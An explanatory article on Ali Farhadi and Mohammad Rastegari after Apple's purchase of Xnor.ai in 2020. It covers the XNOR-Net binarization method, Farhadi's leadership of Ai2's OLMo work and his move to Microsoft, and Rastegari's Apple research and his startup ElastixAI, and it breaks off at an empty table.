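# The founders of Xnor.ai after its sale to Apple: Ali Farhadi and Mohammad Rastegari

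## What was Xnor.ai, and what did Farhadi do at Apple?

Xnor.ai was a Seattle company that made neural networks small and fast enough to run on phones, cameras and other cheap devices. Its founders were Ali Farhadi, a computer vision professor at the University of Washington, and Mohammad Rastegari, a computer vision researcher. They had developed the underlying method at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Apple bought the company in January 2020, and both men went to work there. Farhadi left in 2023 to run Ai2 and has since joined Microsoft. Rastegari moved to Meta and then to a startup called ElastixAI.

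Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behavior, until its outputs are good enough. Inference means using the trained network to produce an output, such as "person", from a new input, such as a camera frame. When Xnor.ai started, an app that labeled photos would typically send each one to a data center, which ran inference on a graphics processor (GPU) and sent back the label. On-device AI, also called edge AI, runs inference on the phone or camera itself.

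In his 2018 talk *At the Edge of AI At the Edge*, Rastegari argued that AI applications could not scale through the cloud, and that privacy and bandwidth were further reasons to avoid it, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's summary. Cost also motivated Farhadi, who recalled in Xconomy's *AI Without the Costly GPU Chips?* being "sick and tired" of students asking for GPU servers at $30,000 each.

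### From research project to sale

Farhadi had been a professor since 2012 and joined Ai2 in 2015 to lead its computer vision research, according to his Ai2 staff biography, *Ali Farhadi*. In March 2016, he and Rastegari published their method, XNOR-Net, with two colleagues. By October, Farhadi was demonstrating it to the New York Times on a $5 Raspberry Pi computer, according to the university's computer science department (UW CSE, 2016). People wrote in to ask about licenses and software kits. Marshall (2018) reports in *This Seattle Startup Is Developing AI Technology that Works for Smartphones* that Farhadi was reluctant to start a company at first, but the two men went ahead.

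Ai2 spun Xnor.ai out in early 2017 with six employees. Ai2 and Madrona Venture Group, a Seattle investor, put in $2.6 million of seed money. Farhadi was chief executive and Rastegari chief technology officer. In their launch announcement, *Xnor.ai Announces $2.6 Million in Seed Funding from Madrona, Allen Institute*, they pitched software for phones, watches, cars and cameras that would keep a user's data on the device. Madrona led a further $12 million round in 2018. Jon Gelsey, who had run the login-software company Auth0, became chief executive that year, and Farhadi moved to the engineering side as "chief Xnor officer".

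The company sold a software platform that let developers who knew little about AI put ready-made models into their own devices. In 2019 it showed a stand-alone object-recognition chip that could run on solar power or, in theory, for 30 years on a coin-sized battery. Its other work that year included a gadget for monitoring grocery shelves and a deal to supply person detection to Wyze, a maker of low-cost security cameras.

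GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, broke the story of the sale on January 15, 2020, when Xnor.ai had about 70 staff. Its anonymous sources said Apple had paid around $200 million, about as much as it had paid for Turi, another Seattle AI startup, in 2016. Apple would not discuss it. Bloomberg's *Apple acquires artificial intelligence company Xnor.ai* (2020) and Reisinger's *Apple buys artificial intelligence startup Xnor.ai* (2020) both credited the figure to GeekWire, so it rests on one outlet's sources. GeekWire also reported that Intel and Amazon had held formal talks with Xnor.ai, and the Financial Times reported an approach from Microsoft.

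### How XNOR-Net works

The networks were convolutional, meaning they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position, the computer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. This sum is called a dot product, and classifying one image takes a great many. AlexNet, a standard network of the time, needed 1.5 billion high-precision operations per image and 249 megabytes of memory for its 61 million weights. Each number normally takes up 32 bits.

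*XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016) reduces each weight to its sign. A positive weight becomes +1 and a negative one becomes −1, so a single bit can store each weight. A network whose weights, and sometimes inputs, take only two values is called a binary network.

Signs carry no information about size, so each filter also keeps one ordinary number, a scaling factor. If W is the filter's n original weights, B their binary version and α the scaling factor, the aim is to minimize the squared error ‖W − αB‖², which expands to α²n − 2α(W·B) plus a constant. For any positive α, the error is smallest when W·B is largest, which happens when every entry of B has the same sign as its weight. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero then gives α = (W·B)/n, the average absolute value of the weights. Each patch of the input gets a scaling factor β in the same way.

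When both vectors in a dot product contain only +1s and −1s, a processor can compute it without multiplying. The bit 1 represents +1, and the bit 0 represents −1. The XNOR logic gate, from which the company took its name, outputs 1 exactly when its two input bits match. Each matching pair adds 1 to the dot product and each mismatched pair subtracts 1. If m of the n pairs match, the result is 2m − n, so the processor only has to count the matches.

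The binary strings 1011 and 1101 match in the first and last places, so XNOR gives 1001. That result has two 1s, so the dot product is 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. Multiplying and adding the original values gives the same answer: (+1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) + (+1)(+1) = 0.

Reducing real numbers to bits loses some information. Suppose the weights are 0.6, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the inputs are 0.5, 1.5, −1 and 1. Their signs are again 1011 and 1101. The exact dot product is 0.4. The scaling factors are 0.5 and 1, and the dot product of the signs is 0, so the binary approximation is 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0.

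A network can learn to tolerate errors like this, up to a point, so Rastegari and colleagues trained their binary networks from scratch instead of converting finished ones. During training they kept the full-precision weights and applied every update to those, since a single update is usually too small to flip a sign. For inference they needed only the signs and the scaling factors. They also had to reorder the layers. In a conventional network, pooling (which keeps, say, the largest value in each neighborhood) can come after the values have been made binary, and then nearly every output is +1. The new order raised AlexNet's accuracy from 30.3% to 44.2%.

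A 2016 processor could do 64 binary operations in one clock cycle. For a typical layer, with 256 channels and 3×3 filters, Rastegari and colleagues calculated a speedup of about 62 times. They measured a speedup of 58 times for a single convolution, excluding memory allocation and access time. The weights took about 32 times less memory.

The method lost accuracy in exchange for this. The test used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The figures below, all from 2016, give the share of validation images for which the network's top prediction was correct.

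| Network | Full precision | Binary weights only | Binary weights and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 60.8% | 51.2% |
| GoogLeNet variant | 71.3% | 65.5% | not reported |

Binary weights alone did not reduce AlexNet's accuracy, but they speed up a convolution only about twofold, and on some processors not at all. The 58-fold speedup also requires binary inputs. With both weights and inputs binary, accuracy fell by 12.4 percentage points on AlexNet and 18.1 on ResNet-18. This was still a real advance on the best previous method of this kind, BinaryNet, which reached 27.9% accuracy on AlexNet.

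Farhadi was more optimistic in public. He told Xconomy in 2017 that the technology would be at least 60 times faster and use 30 times less memory, and would match a standard network's accuracy except for a drop of "1 or 2 percent" on very constrained devices. No network in the 2016 paper combined that speed with that accuracy. The company may well have had better networks by 2017, and its products never used XNOR-Net alone; Rastegari's 2018 talk covered network compression as well as binary operations.

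### What the sale did to customers

Wyze added person detection to its cameras in July 2019. Until then, a camera sent an alert when anything moved, including a tree in the wind. Xnor.ai's software ran on the camera itself and Wyze leased it for an upfront payment, so the feature had no running costs and customers got it free. Four months later, Wyze told customers in a forum post titled *An update regarding Person Detection* that a firmware update in mid-January would remove the feature. Xnor.ai had terminated the lease under a clause that let it do so at any moment without giving a reason.

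Xnor.ai ended its agreement with Wyze at least six weeks before the filing of its merger with Apple, apparently while still independent. Android Police (2019) dated Wyze's notice to November 26, and the merger filing is dated January 8. GeekWire inferred from corporate filings in Delaware that the deal started taking shape in late November, reached a critical point in late December and closed in the second week of January. When the sale became public, it seemed to explain why Wyze's cameras were losing people detection. MacRumors' *Apple's Acquisition of AI Company Leaves Wyze Cameras Without People Detection* (2020) linked the removal to Apple's ownership, though it did mention the earlier notice.

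The coming sale is still the most likely explanation, because the timing fits and a company negotiating with Apple had an obvious reason to drop such a contract. But Xnor.ai declined to tell GeekWire why it had pulled out, and Wyze gave no reason either.

Replacing the software was expensive. Wyze had promised 1.3 million people that person detection would stay free even if it had to run in the cloud, which it eventually did. In the summer of 2020, Wyze admitted that it had badly underestimated the monthly bills and could not absorb them and stay in business (Wyze, 2020). It let anyone with an account from before November 26, 2019 name a price, including zero, and asked newer customers to subscribe. Wyze said an on-device version was hard to build because its cameras had a fraction of the cloud's computing power.

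That is decent evidence of how valuable Xnor.ai's engineering was to a customer, even if the original had faults. One user replying to the November notice complained that three of his cameras detected a person only about 30% of the time.

Xnor.ai had worked on Project Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to analyze drone imagery, and Apple ended that work after buying the company, according to The Information's *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition*. The report relies on one unnamed source.

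### Farhadi at Apple, 2020 to 2023

Most descriptions of Farhadi's job at Apple seem to come from a single sentence written by Ai2, not Apple. When Ai2 (2023) announced him as its next chief executive in June 2023, it said that at Apple he had "led the company's next generation Machine Learning efforts", and its biography of him uses nearly the same words. GeekWire rephrased this as leading "Apple's machine learning initiatives", while 9to5Mac's *Apple's 'next-gen machine learning' leader departs for AI non-profit* called him a key executive but put "reportedly" before Ai2's phrase. None of these accounts gives his job title, the size of his team or the name of his boss.

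John Giannandrea, not Farhadi, was Apple's head of machine learning. Giannandrea, a former Google executive, joined in 2018, and Apple (2025) gave his title as senior vice president for Machine Learning and AI Strategy when it announced his retirement. It is reasonable to guess that Farhadi worked in Giannandrea's organization, but none of these sources confirms it. "Next generation" could mean a research group or the software for an unreleased product, and the phrase came from Farhadi's new employer, which had good reason to make its hire sound important.

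The dates of Farhadi's time at Apple are firmer. In Madrona's *IA Summit 2023 Ali Farhadi*, his former investor said when introducing him that he had spent three and a half years at Apple, which fits January 2020 to July 2023. Sophie Lebrecht worked with Farhadi at Xnor.ai and then at Apple, according to GeekWire, and later followed him to Ai2. Alex Kirchhoff, who designed much of Xnor.ai's inference software, went on to work on AI inference in firmware at Apple, according to Modular's *Alex Kirchhoff*. Rastegari did research at Apple. It is not public where most of the other 70 or so people ended up inside the company.

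Research papers with an Apple affiliation would be better evidence of what Farhadi worked on than a press release. Ai2's biographies and the news stories about his departure don't mention any, but he may still have published some.

They do not connect him with any Apple product either. At the time of the sale, GeekWire suggested that Xnor.ai's technology might be used for longer battery life, better privacy and new developer tools, but these were guesses, and the people it interviewed said they did not know Apple's plans. By contrast, outsiders could see what had become of Apple's purchase of Turi, because by 2020 Apple had released developer tools built on Turi's platform.

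Patents are the most concrete trace of Xnor.ai inside Apple. Trea's *Mohammad Rastegari*, an aggregator's list of patents that name him as an inventor, includes ten US patents in Apple's name, issued between March 2022 and September 2024. They cover inventions including a customizable AI chip, compressed convolutional networks, and ways of packaging binary inference software with model data. Farhadi is also named on one of the ten, for a "butterfly transform layer", but the list would omit any patent he holds without Rastegari. Three more patents on the list are in Xnor.ai's name and one is in Ai2's. The Ai2 patent, on efficiently implementing a convolutional network, has the title closest to that of the 2016 paper, so Apple may not own the original idea outright.

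Each of the ten patents has a matching earlier application in Xnor.ai's name, the last of them published in December 2020. US applications normally become public about 18 months after the first filing, so the inventions were made before the sale, not at Apple as the grant dates might suggest.

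## What did Farhadi do at the Allen Institute for AI, and why did he leave?

Farhadi became Ai2's second permanent chief executive on July 31, 2023. The first, Oren Etzioni, had left in 2022, and Peter Clark, a longtime Ai2 researcher, had been filling in. The search took nearly a year. Ed Lazowska, a University of Washington computer scientist on Ai2's board, told GeekWire that the board had narrowed more than 50 prospects to six finalists and that Farhadi was its top choice.

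Another director, Peter Lee of Microsoft, praised Farhadi's experience as an executive, entrepreneur, academic and researcher, and his ability to turn research into products, of which Xnor.ai was the obvious example. Lazowska also liked that the choice would keep Ai2 close to the university's computer science school. Public praise for a new hire is weak evidence of why a board chose him, but Ai2 did have a large engineering project to finish.

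That project was OLMo, short for Open Language Model, which Ai2 had announced before it hired Farhadi. Lazowska considered it important work that universities could not do and companies would not. Ai2's newsletter introducing Farhadi, *Our new CEO, a Best Paper Award at CVPR* (2023), also linked to a podcast with Iz Beltagy and Dirk Groeneveld, who were already leading OLMo's research and engineering.

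Farhadi inherited the unfinished OLMo project, its leaders and a staff of about 200. Etzioni had told GeekWire that Paul Allen's estate was supplying more than 95% of Ai2's $100 million in funding for 2022 and had committed to supporting the institute in perpetuity. Ai2 released the first OLMo in early 2024. By the time Farhadi left, it had released two more generations and a family of models that interpret images.

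It is hard to tell from outside how much of this was Farhadi's doing. In an interview with The Letter Two (2024), he described Ai2's first decade as a time of proving itself and said he now wanted it to have a broader impact. Nathan Lambert, who joined in October 2023 and organized much of the work on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, credits large team efforts in his detailed inside account, *Farewell Ai2* (Interconnects), and doesn't mention Farhadi. As chief executive, Farhadi would have contributed mostly through budgets, hiring and priorities, which leave few public traces.

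### What a fully open release contains

A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. Training produces a file of weights. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes just that file, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Anyone can then download, run and adapt the model, but outsiders can't see exactly what text it learned from or repeat the training.

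The developer of a fully open model publishes the rest as well. OLMo 3, from late 2025, is Ai2's most complete example. According to *Olmo 3*, a summary of the technical report, the release includes the finished models and the text mixture and code for each stage of training. It also includes intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the team saved during training. Ai2 calls the whole package the "model flow".

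Researchers can use the checkpoints to restart training from the middle with different data and see what changes, and they can count how often a name or fact appeared in the training data. Yuan He, then at the University of Oxford, used OLMo to study how the frequency of names in the training data leads models to treat equivalent facts differently. In Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), he said the work was possible only because OLMo was fully open.

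OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in April 2025, makes some of this available to people who don't train models. When a user asks OLMo a question on Ai2's website, the tool searches trillions of tokens of training data for text that matches parts of the answer and shows the user the documents that contain it (Ai2, 2025). If OLMo gives a bridge's opening date, for example, the user can check whether the same wording appears in a training document and what kind of document it is. When Ai2 released OLMo 3, it updated the tool so that researchers could also link the model's reasoning steps to the data, according to GeekWire.

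A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the text is true or that this particular document caused the answer, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of places. A model can also rephrase an idea it learned, which leaves no matching text to find. Even so, outsiders could not build such a tool for Llama 3.1, because they don't have Meta's training data.

### The models

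The first OLMo models had 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (weights) and were trained on at least 2 trillion tokens. OLMo 2 followed in November 2024 in 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter sizes, trained on up to 5 trillion tokens. Ai2's *Language models* describes OLMo 2 as better than other fully open models and competitive with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Ai2 released a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 in early 2025. The announcement, *OLMo 2 32B*, called the model the first fully open one to outperform OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. This was a milestone for open research more than for AI in general, because GPT-3.5 was over two years old by then and GPT-4o mini was OpenAI's budget model.

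Tülu 3, also from November 2024, is a recipe for post-training. A model fresh from its main training only continues text, and post-training turns it into something that follows instructions. The recipe has three main steps:

1. The model imitates examples of good answers.
2. It learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other.
3. It attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions, and gets a reward when it is right.

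Lambert says the Tülu team coined the name for the third step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The team wanted to start from Meta's own base model and beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3. Ai2 released training data for versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. O'Brien (2025) reports in *AI nonprofit CEO says 'closed nature' of most artificial intelligence research hinders* that the largest version rivaled models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on several benchmarks. Because these versions started from Llama 3.1, Ai2 could publish everything about the post-training but nothing about the data behind the base model. Ai2's largest and strongest language model of the period was therefore not fully open in the way OLMo is.

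Molmo models take images as well as text. The largest of the original family had 72 billion parameters, and Ai2 published the image-and-text datasets it had built to train them. Molmo 2, released little more than a year later, added video, including the ability to point at objects and track them. An 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2 beat the original 72-billion-parameter model on key benchmarks.

OLMo 3 came in 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. Its main training used about 5.9 trillion tokens, according to *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*. A second stage added 100 billion tokens weighted toward math, code and question answering, and a third used 50 to 100 billion tokens, including long documents, to teach the model to handle longer inputs. Ai2 then post-trained separate versions to follow instructions and to reason step by step. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version scored 96.1%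 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the base model of that size beat comparable fully open models such as Marin and Apertus.

Ai2 released OLMo Hybrid in March 2026, the month Farhadi left. Standard language models use attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows steeply as the text gets longer. OLMo Hybrid replaces some attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size. Ai2 reports that the model matched earlier ones with roughly half the training data in some cases.

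None of these models led the field. Lambert describes the OLMo work as "obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even against models of similar size, and says the team reacted too slowly to the arrival of reasoning models. He thinks the best of the work served well as research infrastructure, and recalls visiting a leading machine learning university where many graduate students said they were building on OLMo.

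### The NSF and Nvidia award

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chipmaker Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open AI models for science. Nvidia's share was $77 million. Noah Smith, a senior research director at Ai2, leads the project, called OMAI, with partners at four universities.

Ai2 argues for spending the money openly partly because, by its own internal estimate, 82% of a training effort in some cases goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. Companies normally keep those experiments private, so others have to repeat them. Even if the share were much lower, there would still be a lot of work worth sharing.

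When Farhadi left, he said Ai2 had released more than 300 models and other artifacts, with more than 33 million downloads. By August 2026, Ai2 was reporting more than 50 million downloads since spring 2024 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*. The two totals may not cover the same things, and neither shows how many people used the models, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly.

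### Why Farhadi left

Ai2 announced on March 12, 2026, that Farhadi was stepping down, and his last day was March 13. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the move for about six months. Hilf said Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. He said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace with those companies was the best use of philanthropic money.

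The funding figures support him. Spread evenly over five years, the NSF and Nvidia award comes to about $30 million a year. Ai2's total funding for 2022 was $100 million. Even if Ai2 had spent both sums entirely on training, its budget would have been a small fraction of a large AI company's.

Later that month, GeekWire added a second explanation from unnamed people familiar with the situation. Ai2 by then relied mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation for which Allen had left instructions and which launched publicly in August 2025. The sources said the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with grants for specific proposals. They expected it to favor real-world applications of AI over building open foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt. Ai2's plans for 2026 were fully funded, so any shortfall would come after that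 year.

A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader program strategies. The reply leaves open how the fund will award money, which was the point at issue, so it is not a denial.

The two explanations fit together fairly well. Hilf emphasized Farhadi's ambitions and their cost, while GeekWire's sources emphasized a funder that no longer wanted to pay for as much model building. Hilf was not a detached observer, since he had run Vulcan, the Allen company that used to fund Ai2, and he had no reason to publicize a disagreement with the new fund. The unnamed sources may have had their own grievances, but some other evidence supports their account. The talks between Hilf and Farhadi began around September 2025, shortly after the fund's launch. Lambert, writing under his own name, says it was clear after OLMo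 3 that "some changes were coming", and that he never got another big post-training project started.

The fund also supports a program to build open models for biological design at the Allen Institute, a separate organization, according to the institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*.

The most likely explanation is that Farhadi wanted to train much bigger models just as his main funder was losing interest in training models at all. Either would have been a good reason to leave. In his farewell statement, Farhadi praised Ai2's "position of real strength" and gave no reason for leaving.

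### The move to Microsoft

Less than two weeks after the announcement, Farhadi said he was joining Microsoft. Three colleagues went with him: Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo and was a co-principal investigator on the NSF and Nvidia project; Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo; and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington.

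By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten people who had made the move. The other six were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures", which is fair as a share of 200 staff but misleading about their importance. GeekWire said the group included the core of the OLMo effort, and Groeneveld had been one of OLMo's two leads before Farhadi arrived.

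They joined the Microsoft Superintelligence team, which builds Microsoft's own models so that the company depends less on OpenAI. Sources differ on who runs the team, mostly because they date from different months. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft's AI division, was to lead the team when it was set up in November 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). In March 2026 he stopped overseeing Microsoft's consumer Copilot products to focus on the team. Farhadi joined as a corporate vice president reporting directly to him, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Team With Key Hire*, and GeekWire still named Suleyman as the team's leader in May.

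By late August, GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) was calling Farhadi "the head of the Superintelligence team". Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in December, according to Lichtenberg's *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (2026). So Farhadi probably took over the team between May and August, while Suleyman stayed in charge of the division above it. None of these reports describes a formal handover, and Farhadi may have been running the team day to day before he had the title.

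The team has built models for coding, cybersecurity and image generation, and is working with the Mayo Clinic on a healthcare model that uses the clinic's data. Microsoft has not made its frontier models open, so Farhadi and his former Ai2 colleagues now do much of their work in private.

### Ai2 since March 2026

Clark, who had been interim chief executive before Farhadi's appointment, took the job again. The board said it wanted someone with scientific depth, experience running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and Hilf admitted that the combination was rare. Clark was still interim chief executive in August, and the headlines on Ai2's news page through November don't mention a permanent successor.

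Ai2 kept working on OLMo, and Iz Beltagy, the other original lead, came back to run its research. In May the institute switched on a new cluster of Nvidia machines, which the NSF and Nvidia project paid for, and Beltagy listed new model designs and larger-scale pretraining among the team's plans. In October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and so need less computation to run than their size suggests.

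Ai2's monthly newsletters last led with a new OLMo language model in March, when OLMo Hybrid came out, going by Ai2's *Newsletter archive*. Lead items since then have included a web-browsing agent, two robotics or motion models, and partnerships in medicine and climate science. Lambert, who has also left Ai2, wrote that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind the leading labs as they had ever been, and falling further behind.

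The newer work leans toward applications, as GeekWire's sources had predicted. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 has also been recruiting someone to find more partners. According to the job advertisement, *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*, Ai2's mission is to develop "breakthrough AI that solves the world's biggest problems", and one test of a good partnership is whether it "unlocks funding for a roadmap we already want to pursue".

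## What did Rastegari do after the sale?

Rastegari stayed at Apple for about four years, slightly longer than Farhadi, and his work there is better documented because he published research. His personal website still lists him as a senior technical manager in Apple's AI and machine learning organization. He joined Meta in 2024 as a distinguished scientist, according to GeekWire. By May 2025 he was chief executive of ElastixAI, a Seattle startup that is trying to make large language models cheaper to run.

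### Running a model from flash storage

A phone or laptop has a working memory, called DRAM, and flash memory, which stores photos and apps. Flash holds at least ten times as much as DRAM but is much slower to read. Programs normally load a whole language model into DRAM before running it. A model with 7 billion weights takes up more than 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which was too much for most phones in 2023.

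Rastegari and seven Apple colleagues wrote *LLM in a flash* (Alizadeh, Mirzadeh et al., 2023). Their method keeps most of a language model's weights in flash memory and loads only the ones the model is about to use.

The method relies on the fact that some language models produce a great many zeros. Each layer of a model has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part holds most of the weights and consists of thousands of units called neurons. If x is the layer's input, and neuron i has incoming weights uᵢ and outgoing weights dᵢ, the output is essentially

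ReLU(u₁·x)d₁ + ReLU(u₂·x)d₂ + …

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Whenever uᵢ·x is negative, neuron i adds nothing to the output, so the computer doesn't need either set of that neuron's weights. In OPT 6.7B, the main test model, about 97% of the neurons output zero for a typical token.

The team kept the attention weights, about a third of the model, in DRAM all the time. They handled the feed-forward weights in three steps:

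1. Computing every uᵢ·x to find the useful neurons would mean loading all the incoming weights. A small extra network predicts which neurons will be active instead.
2. Neighboring tokens tend to use many of the same neurons. The program keeps the neurons that the last few tokens used and loads only the new ones.
3. Flash is fast at long continuous reads and slow at short scattered ones. The computer always needs uᵢ and dᵢ together, so the team stored them side by side, which doubled the length of each read.

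The table shows how long an Apple M1 Max laptop chip takes to load weights for each token when DRAM has room for about half the model.

| Method | Read from flash | Read speed | Loading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load everything | 13.4 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half the model in DRAM | 6.7 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Add the predictor | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
| Add reuse of recent neurons | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
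| Add side-by-side storage | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

The predictor cut the amount of data read from flash to a seventh, but reading it took only a third less time because the scattered reads ran at a fifth of the speed. The layout of the weights in flash therefore mattered a great deal.

Including computation, the time per token fell from 3,182 to 669 milliseconds on the laptop's main processor. On a desktop with an Nvidia graphics card, it fell from 2,218 to 84 milliseconds, or about 12 tokens per second. Accuracy barely changed on the three tests the team ran with the predictor.

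These speedups look large partly because the baseline reloads the entire model for every token. A fairer baseline keeps half the model in DRAM and reloads the other half. Compared with that baseline, the method made Falcon 7B about 2.8 times faster on the laptop's processor. It made Phi-2, a smaller model that produces fewer zeros, only 1.3 times faster.

Alizadeh and colleagues also found that their approach used more energy overall than an ordinary model of similar size, because it drew less power but took longer. Energy use matters on a phone, but they tested only laptops and desktops. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) still describes the energy needed to move data out of flash as an obstacle, and proposes doing the arithmetic inside the flash memory instead.

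### OpenELM

In April 2024 Apple released OpenELM, a family of four language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters. The paper *OpenELM* (Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues, 2024) credits Sachin Mehta with leading the project and Rastegari and Peter Zatloukal with "additional lead contributions".

Most language models give every layer the same shape. OpenELM's layers start narrow near the input and widen toward the output, on the theory that this makes better use of a fixed number of parameters. Suppose a model has N layers, numbered from 0 to N − 1, and represents each token with d numbers. Its attention heads, which each compare tokens in their own way, work on h numbers apiece. Layer i then has

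- αᵢd/h attention heads, where αᵢ = 0.5 + 0.5i/(N − 1)
- a feed-forward part with βᵢd neurons, where βᵢ = 0.5 + 3.5i/(N − 1)

In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, d is 2,048, h is 64 and N is 28. The first layer therefore has 16 heads and 1,024 neurons, and the last has 32 heads and 8,192 neurons.

OpenELM had close ties to Ai2's work. Mehta had developed the layer-wise method in a 2020 paper with co-authors including Hanna Hajishirzi, who later co-led OLMo. Nearly a third of OpenELM's training text came from Dolma, which Ai2 had built for OLMo. Apple trained OpenELM only on public datasets and published the weights, training and evaluation code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, so the release was about as open as OLMo's.

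Mehta and colleagues compared the 1.1-billion-parameter OpenELM with the first OLMo, which had 1.2 billion. OpenELM averaged 45.93% on a set of five tests and OLMo 43.57%, although OpenELM had trained on half as many tokens (1.5 trillion against 3 trillion). OpenELM also led by 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points on two other sets of tests. The comparison doesn't show how much the layer shapes helped, because the models also differed in their training data and other design choices. Both models were weak. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers, they scored 27% and 26%, barely better than guessing.

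OpenELM was also much slower than OLMo, generating 92 tokens per second on the same Nvidia card, compared with OLMo's 203. Mehta and colleagues traced much of the gap to unoptimized code for normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network and that OpenELM performs more than three times as often as OLMo. Faster code raised OpenELM's speed to only 113 tokens per second. Although OpenELM used parameters and training data efficiently, it lacked the speed that had mattered most at Xnor.ai.

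In 2026, a small language model can hold a conversation or summarize a document on a local chip that draws a few watts. The chip startup Apex Compute reports running Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at 4.5 watts.

### From Meta to ElastixAI

At Meta, Rastegari led the work to make Llama 405B run efficiently, according to *ElastixAI Emerges From Stealth With FPGA Approach to Gen AI Supercomputing* (James, 2026). Ai2 used this model as the base for its largest version of Tülu 3. Rastegari told James that 20 tokens per second was enough for voice conversations when he joined Meta, but that reasoning models, which generate a lot of text in the background before they answer, now need about 200.

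ElastixAI's other founders are Saman Naderiparizi, the chief technology officer, and Mahyar Najibi, the chief scientist. Naderiparizi led hardware engineering at Xnor.ai and then became a senior engineering manager at Apple. Najibi worked at the self-driving company Waymo and then at Apple, where he helped measure and improve OpenELM's performance. He has no reported link to Xnor.ai. Jon Gelsey, Xnor.ai's former chief executive, sits on ElastixAI's board and runs its strategy and marketing.

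GeekWire reported in 2025 that the company had raised $16 million "of a larger round" led by the venture capital firm FUSE. James and the company later said the total was $18 million, probably because more money came in before the round closed.

At that stage Rastegari called the platform "mostly software-oriented", and the founders planned to support edge devices as well as the cloud. By the launch on February 25, 2026, they were focusing on data centers. They offered a rack of servers built around FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, along with software to run language models on them.

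### Why memory limits text generation

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights the model uses. If a model has 7 billion 16-bit weights (14 GB) and the chip's memory delivers 1,000 GB per second, reading the weights takes 14 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 71 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 14 billion operations. A chip that can do 100 trillion operations per second finishes this in 0.14 milliseconds and spends about 99% of its time waiting for memory. Training avoids most of this waiting because the chip processes many tokens with each weight it reads.

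One remedy is to store each weight in fewer bits. XNOR-Net had already used one bit, the minimum. With 4-bit weights the same model takes up 3.5 GB, and the limit rises to about 286 tokens per second. Real gains are smaller. When Mehta and colleagues switched the 3-billion-parameter OpenELM from 16 bits to 4 on a MacBook, its speed rose from 34 to 60 tokens per second.

A chip also needs suitable circuits to get the full benefit of a small number format. Nvidia's H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and Rastegari told James that operators who worked around this in software got about 10% of the potential gain.

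ElastixAI's software gives an FPGA only the circuits that a particular model needs. If researchers found that a model worked well with 3-bit weights, for example, engineers could reconfigure the chips they already had to do 3-bit arithmetic. Rastegari estimated that a custom chip takes more than three years to get from design to production. He said some companies had to redesign their chips when mixture-of-experts models became popular.

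The founders also want to save money on memory. They told EEJournal (*FPGAs Beating GPUs at LLM Inference*) that the fastest kinds cost 10 to 10,000 times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM or older high-speed memory, and that the cheaper kinds have enough bandwidth for inference. These savings may matter more than the rewiring, since an FPGA still has to read the weights from memory.

### The claims and the case for GPUs

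ElastixAI promised up to 50 times lower total cost and 80% less power in its launch press release. Rastegari gave more cautious figures three weeks later in *CEO Interview with Dr. Mohammad Rastegari of Elastix.AI* (Nenni, 2026).

| Source | Cost | Power | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
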